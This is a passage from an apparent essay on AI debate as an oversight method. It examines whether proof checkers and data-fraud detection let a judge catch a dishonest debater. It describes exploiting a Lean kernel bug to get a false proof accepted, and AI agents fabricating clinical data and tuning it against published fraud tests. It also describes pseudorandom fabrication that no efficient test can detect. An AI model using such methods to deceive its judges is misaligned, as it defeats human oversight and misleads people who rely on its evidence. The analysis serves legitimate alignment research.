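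### How much has the cost of locating errors fallen?

Axiom's result is good evidence that finding errors in written proofs now takes far less time. A project lasting less than a month found an error that specialists had missed for 40 years. The agents also had to do more than translate the proof. When an agent fails to formalize a step, the step may be wrong or the agent may be unable to prove it, so the failure alone does not locate an error. In the 1986 proof, counterexamples showed that the error was real.

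Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the work, also gives some support for Barnes's view that debaters can often judge a lemma before they can prove it. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out that another was wrong about the denominators in a certain series. The second agent checked, agreed and gave up its planned proof.

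However, the agents shared a goal, and none was trying to make the others accept a false lemma. The published proofs also contained honest mistakes, which may be easier to find than flaws chosen to be hard to find. Faster formalization makes little difference to the argument about ranges, because no debater could write it out.

### Fooling the checker

A dishonest debater could also attack the proof checker itself. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI help, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that, starting from any positive whole number n, repeatedly replacing n with n/2 if it is even and 3n + 1 if it is odd eventually gives 1. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the file exploited a missing check in the kernel, the part of Lean that makes the final decision on whether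 a proof is valid.

The file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda made the check that Lean's kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the supposed proof exploited both bugs. On July 28, another user reduced the file to a short proof of a plain contradiction. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of that report.

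This flaw was quick to locate because a proof of a contradiction clearly shows that something is wrong. A plausible falsehood proved with the same bug might have gone unnoticed for longer. Independent checkers make such attacks harder, since a false proof has to exploit a separate bug in each one. Anthropic ran two external checkers on its Fermat proof. But training that rewarded debaters for getting proofs accepted would also reward them for finding such bugs.

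### Does the formal statement match the claim?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. Someone might state Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers and forget that Lean counts 0 as one of them. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would at least make the statement impossible to prove. A mistake that made a statement too weak would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof.

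Checking the statement can be a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. Xena reports no known claim that anyone has carefully checked all the definitions of those groups. The best evidence that they are right is that Axiom proved the theorem. If a definition had left out a real simple group, the list would have been incomplete and the theorem false. But the proof is weaker evidence that no definition is too broad.

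Even so, 5,600 lines are only about one in 7,700 of the lines Axiom produced. An opponent could read them all and point to a definition that seemed wrong, and the judge would then need to look only at that definition and whatever it depends on. Doubly-efficient debate suits this well because the text is short enough for both debaters to work through completely.

In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena found that the code for around 38 of 290 results did not even state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper, not the conjecture itself. A judge who saw only the words "checked in Lean" on such a paper would wrongly assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

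A correct formal theorem also doesn't show that the written argument accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that an AI system can change the meaning of a faulty step until Lean accepts it. They report that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out good translations of ordinary papers.

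If a judge wants to know whether a theorem is true, a correctly stated Lean theorem with any valid proof is enough, even if that proof differs from the written one. But to find out whether a particular written argument is sound, someone has to compare it with the Lean version. Asher (2026) did this for selected parts of the Fermat proof in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*. One AI agent compared a published result with its Lean counterpart, and another challenged the comparison. Some intermediate results differed from the papers in scope or definition, but none of the differences revealed a mathematical error.

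### Steps that rest on judgement or observation

Most questions people want to settle by debate are not purely mathematical. In the debate about the iceberg with an air bubble, Lean could check the algebra, but not whether the equations describe the iceberg. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, it could check the statistics, but not whether a study had a clear methodological flaw. Similarly, a formal proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification describes what the user wanted.

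A proof checker can still make such debates much easier by separating the reasoning from its premises. In the earlier example of an argument with 30 steps, each 96% likely to be right, the conclusion had a 29% chance of holding. If 25 of the steps are mathematical and Lean confirms them, five remain in doubt, and the chance rises to 82%. The debaters can then spend all their time on those five.

Formal checking helps little when most of the steps rest on judgement, as in a long contract or a diagnosis. Its value also depends on the unchecked premises being true. The proof checker Lean would accept a correct calculation based on invented measurements.

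## Is fabricating evidence cheaper than detecting the fabrication?

Fabricating evidence takes far less time than the most reliable way of detecting it. A computer can invent the results of a medical trial in seconds, while repeating the trial to check them can take years. Faster checks work only if the fabricator was careless or if someone can compare a few of the claimed facts with the real world.

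*Tools of the data detective*, a review of methods for finding fake data in psychology, defines fabrication as an intentional attempt to create false data that produce a desired outcome. The definition excludes p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses of real data until one gives a significant result.

A fabricator knows which statements are false, whereas a debater who uses an obfuscated argument usually does not. Pointing to the wrong step refutes an obfuscated argument, but pointing to an invented blood pressure reading proves nothing, because it looks just like a real one. To expose it, the opponent needs evidence from outside the debate that computation cannot supply, such as the clinic's original record or a new reading.

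### What raw data reveal

Medical journals have some of the clearest evidence on how much fabrication each kind of check catches. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) examined all 526 randomized trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. At first Carlisle, an editor there, asked for the spreadsheet of individual patients' data only when a trial looked suspicious. From early 2019, the journal asked for it on submission for every trial from seven countries that submitted many papers.

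Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%) and in 6 of the 373 without (2%). This comparison exaggerates the value of spreadsheets, because the early requests for them went to suspicious trials. It is fairer to compare trials from before and after the policy changed in March 2019. Among trials from the five countries that submitted the most, Carlisle found false data in 12 of 179 before the change (7%) and in 44 of 115 afterwards (38%).

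"False data" included copied tables, impossible values and incorrect calculations, so some of these cases may have been honest mistakes. Carlisle judged 43 of the 526 trials to be fatally flawed, but acknowledged that this was one person's opinion.

Spreadsheets make fabrication easier to detect because they contain far more numbers that have to be consistent with each other. A typical paper reports about ten averages for the patients' characteristics at the start of the trial, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle colored the cells by value, looked for repeated sequences and counted final digits. Occasionally the paper alone was enough. One trial reported 32 rates, such as 26 patients out of 100, and every numerator was even. If odd and even numerators were equally likely, the chance of this would be about one in four billion.

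Carlisle had earlier developed a test that takes little work and needs only the published averages. In a randomized trial, chance alone decides which patients join which group, so the p-values for differences in age or height should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. People who invent data often make the groups too similar. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* recounts how Carlisle applied the test to one researcher's trials in 2012, which led to an investigation and 172 retractions. But 61 of the 73 submitted trials in which Carlisle found false data passed a version of this test.

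Inspecting a spreadsheet takes longer and can still miss fabrication. Carlisle noticed repeated sequences in one spreadsheet only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. In another spreadsheet, with 536 rows and 91 columns, Carlisle found copied segments only after sorting the rows by age, height and weight.

Sometimes a request for the data is enough to cast doubt on a paper. *Can I trust this paper?* describes how the journal editor T. Miyakawa asked for the data behind 41 papers with suspiciously beautiful results. Researchers withdrew 21 of the papers immediately, and the journal rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or did not match the results. This doesn't prove fabrication. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that only an investigation can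 establish why published data are wrong, but that the reason matters little to readers, who want to know whether they can rely on the paper. The reason also matters little to a judge in a debate, who needs to know whether the evidence is reliable.

### Testing detectors on known fakes

Carlisle had no way to count the fakes that passed every check. Hartgerink and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, avoided this problem by paying researchers to fabricate data. In their first study, 39 participants invented averages and standard deviations for experiments on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The study compared these with 36 genuine sets of results from a large replication project.

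Checking whether groups were too similar detected fabrication little better than guessing. Checking for standard deviations that varied too little, or for effects that were too large, worked fairly well. The typical fabricated effect was a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.66 for the typical genuine effect. The best test of the standard deviations flagged 9 of the 39 fabricated datasets and none of the genuine ones.

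The second study used raw data from the Stroop task, in which people name the ink color of a word that spells a different color. Tests of variation, effect size and the relations between variables ranged from fairly good to excellent at telling 28 fake data sets from 21 genuine ones. Tests of digits, which fraud investigators often use, did no better than chance.

These results are better suited to checking a suspicious study than to screening every study. Suppose 2% of 10,000 studies are fabricated, and a test flags 9 in every 39 fabricated studies (23%) and 1% of genuine ones. It would flag 46 fabricated studies and 98 genuine ones. Hartgerink and colleagues advise against widespread automatic use and recommend comparing suspicious data with genuine data on the same topic.

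Machine learning can produce detectors for particular kinds of fakery. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* describes fake samples made in three ways: picking random numbers within the observed range, reusing values from the real data, and repeatedly deleting values from a real sample and filling the gaps with estimates. Detectors were trained on half of a collection of 100 real and 50 fake samples and tested on the other half. But a fabricator with a copy of a detector can test fakes against it until one passes. Even if the detector catches 99% of a program's fakes, this takes only about 100 attempts.

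### Fabrication with AI

In 2023, Andrea Taloni and two colleagues had GPT-4 invent a data set that made one kind of corneal transplant look better than another, contrary to real evidence. Specialists who examined the data for *Nature* found patients whose names did not match their recorded sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no relation between eye measurements before and after surgery.

A fabricator who knows about such mistakes can avoid them. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o generated records of surgical patients from a single prompt, for comparison with 6,388 real cases. One version of the prompt described 13 clinical measurements in words, and another gave summary statistics from the real data. Medical papers routinely publish such statistics, so a fabricator can look them up.

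Asking for images instead of tables may not help much. *AI deepfake* (Taloni, Taloni and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o can produce near-authentic photographs of the back of the eye.

Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-4o. A current AI agent can write a program that simulates each patient, run the published fraud tests on the output and fix whatever the tests flag. Carlisle's success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the same inspection would catch data fabricated by an AI debater.

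### How many observations a test needs

A statistical test also needs enough data, however much computing power is available. Suppose a laboratory claims that its procedure produces each of a million possible outcomes equally often, but the data come from a program that produces only half of them. An opponent who doesn't know which half can only look for repeated outcomes.

Any two observations match with probability one in a million if the claim is true and one in 500,000 if it is false. Among 100 observations there are 4,950 pairs, so the chance of at least one match is about 0.5% if the claim is true and 1% if it is false, and the opponent learns almost nothing from looking for matches. With 1,000 observations, the expected number of matches is 0.5 if the claim is true and 1 if it is false. With 6,000, it is 18 if the claim is true and 36 if it is false, and an opponent who alleges fabrication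 after seeing 26 or more matches will be right about 95% of the time.

In general, this kind of test needs about √N/ε² observations. N is the number of possible outcomes, and ε is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. In the example, √N is 1,000 and ε is ½. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) proves that a test that counts repeats needs only about this many observations, and *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) describes a proof that no test can reduce the number by more than a constant factor.

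N grows quickly when each observation has many parts. Forty yes-or-no facts about a patient have 2⁴⁰ possible combinations, so checking that all of them are equally likely would take about a million patients. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, reduce this number by looking only for differences that some limited class F of tests can detect. They measure the distance between distributions P and Q as

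dist_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of | E_P[f] − E_Q[f] |,

where each test f outputs 0 or 1, and E_P[f] is its average output on data from P. F might contain every short series of yes-or-no questions that picks out a subgroup of patients. If F has VC dimension d (the measure of complexity used earlier for backdoors), about d/ε² observations are enough. For d = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 2,000, ignoring constants.

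### Data that no efficient test can expose

Bun and colleagues show that polynomially many observations are enough even if F contains every test that a circuit of some fixed polynomial size can perform. But fabricated data that pass every test in F will go undetected, no matter how they were made.

If one-way functions exist, a fabricator can make fake data by stretching a short secret key into an enormous table of random-looking numbers, which a simulation turns into realistic ages and blood pressures. The key determines every entry, so the fabricator can compute record number 17 million on request without storing the others. A saved copy of the debater that has the key will give the same answer, so cross-examination will not expose a contradiction.

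Faking a small data set doesn't even require cryptography. If the fabricator has an accurate model of some population and a source of real randomness, the simulated patients follow the same distribution as real ones, and no test can tell them apart. But the data have to support a false conclusion, so the model must differ from reality somewhere. A detector with real data on the same subject may be able to find the difference, but one without such data may mistake it for an ordinary discovery.

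### A judge who can check only consistency

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a drug works, and the judge starts out thinking both answers are equally likely. The honest debater presents real data that correctly show whether the drug has an effect, and the dishonest one presents simulated data showing the opposite.

When the simulations are accurate, the judge sees one data set of each kind in both cases and can't tell which is real, so any verdict is right only half the time. More computing power won't help, and neither will more rounds if the dishonest debater can simulate whatever an honest debater would say next.

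Asking for more detail exposes a debater whose simulation is incomplete. A spreadsheet of patient data with 91 columns has 4,095 pairs of columns, and each pair should be realistically related. A person who makes up numbers one by one can't keep track of all these relations, but a program that simulates how each patient's illness develops can produce all the columns together, so adding detail takes little extra computation.

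Consistency checks are also weak against a lie that changes everything by the same proportion. In *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025) consider a verifier who can compare the probabilities of two outcomes and gets help from a prover who may be lying. If a source produces 100 outcomes equally often, every comparison will show equal probabilities. The same would be true of 10,000 outcomes, so a prover can claim 10,000 without contradicting any comparison. A reliable estimate of one outcome's probability would expose the lie. Biswas and colleagues show how the verifier can get such estimates with the prover's help, using a number of queries that grows only as a power of log N.

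### Getting help from someone who may be lying

An opponent who knows how the data were faked can prove it with far fewer observations than a statistical test needs. In the example with a million outcomes, suppose the opponent knows which half of the outcomes the program uses, and the judge can still draw new observations from the program. The judge secretly flips a coin. On heads, the judge shows the opponent a new observation, and on tails, a random number between one and a million. The opponent has to say which it is.

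If the program uses only half the outcomes, the opponent can answer "observation" whenever the number is in that half and be right 75% of the time. If the source uses all million outcomes equally, nobody can do better than 50%. A judge who requires at least 63 correct answers out of 100 will reach the right verdict more than 99% of the time. This takes about 50 observations instead of 6,000.

The coin has to stay secret, because an opponent who saw it would always answer correctly. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) proves that private coins matter beyond this example. For some properties, they reduce the number of observations from about √N to a constant. If the verifier reveals each coin flip immediately, the number of observations multiplied by the length of the conversation must be at least about as large as the number of observations needed without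 help.

Biswas and colleagues note that confirming a source is genuine, meaning that all N outcomes are equally likely, takes about √N observations with or without a prover. In this example, exposing a fake source therefore takes far less data than confirming a genuine one.

Other claims about data lie between these extremes. *Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) considers quantities such as the number of different outcomes a source can produce. If there are N possible outcomes, estimating such a quantity without help takes about N/log N observations, but checking an untrusted prover's figure takes about √N. For a million outcomes, that is roughly 72,000 observations to estimate and 1,000 to check, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The paper's theorem allows the prover to know the whole distribution. *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties*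 studies what a prover can do in polynomial time, which is closer to a real debater's situation.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues apply the same idea to prediction in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020). They point out that checking whether a company ran its training program correctly won't reveal that it used bad data. Their verifier instead uses a small sample of its own to check that the model is nearly the best in its class. Measuring the model's error rate is easy, but confirming that no other model in the class would do much better is harder.

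One class of rules predicts recovery for every patient whose score is above some cutoff. The prover says that 15% of all patients scored below 40 and recovered, and another 15% scored above 60 and did not recover. A cutoff of 60 or less gets the second group wrong, and a higher one gets the first group wrong, so every such rule has an error rate of at least 15%. The verifier only has to check the two percentages. For a class of rules with d separate cutoffs, verification takes about √d observations, while finding a good rule takes about d. But Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues also construct a class for which verification takes about as many observations as finding a good rule.

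They suggest using such proofs to check some kinds of scientific study without fully repeating them. Patient privacy is another obstacle. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) examines how a verifier can use an untrusted prover's help while protecting the privacy of the people in the verifier's own sample.

### When one measurement is enough

Debate has an advantage over a single prover because a judge who can make even one measurement can use it where the debaters disagree. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) gives the example of choosing between two AI models that predict how proteins interact. Checking one prediction may require making the proteins and imaging them with an electron microscope.

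In their simplest protocol, the judge compares two models by picking proteins at random and asking two competing provers for each model's prediction and the true result. If the provers' reports differ, the judge checks one of the differences. One prover is honest, so the one who was wrong must be the liar, and the judge relies on the other's reports for everything else. If the judge will accept a model whose error rate is up to five percentage points higher than the better model's, the protocol needs about 400 proteins, ignoring constant factors, but the judge does at most one experiment.

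The honest debater still has to know the true result for all 400 proteins, so the protocol moves most of the work of detection from the judge to that debater. Canetti and colleagues reduce this work by relaxing the accuracy requirement. If the judge accepts up to 50% more error on top of the five points, the debaters need true results for only about five proteins. Real measurements are also noisy, so two honest laboratories can report different values, and a dishonest debater can hide small lies within the range of normal disagreement.

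A judge can also check existing records instead of making new measurements. Suppose a report says that 600 of 1,000 patients recovered, when only 500 did. One in six of the claimed recoveries is false, so if someone can contact the patients, checking 17 of those recoveries at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. Repeating the trial instead would take about 270 new patients to distinguish a recovery rate of 50% from one of 60%, with a 5% risk of error either way.

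| Claimed recovery rate, when the true rate is 50% | Claimed recoveries to check | New patients needed to repeat the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 32 | About 1,080 |
| 60% | 17 | About 270 |
| 75% | 8 | About 40 |
| 90% | 6 | About 13 |

Halving the size of a small lie roughly doubles the number of records that must be checked to expose it, but quadruples the size of the new trial needed. Participants in the study by Hartgerink and colleagues invented exaggerated effects, which either method would expose relatively easily.

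The fabricator has to commit to the records before learning which ones the judge will check. Unless the opponent can tell the judge which record is crucial, it must also take many lies to change the conclusion.

Checking records doesn't reveal omissions. The fabricator could raise the recovery rate from 50% to 60% by leaving out 167 patients who did not recover, and every remaining record would be genuine. To catch this, the judge needs a list, made before the results were known, of everyone who joined the trial.

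The detector gains the advantage when checking a few facts takes little work and the fabricator cannot predict which ones the judge will check. Computer experiments favor the detector most, because an opponent with the code and the random numbers can rerun them exactly, with about as much computation as an honest run takes. The detector is worst off when an event left no trace. If the debaters disagree about what someone said in an unrecorded conversation, the judge has nothing to measure and can only compare two consistent stories.
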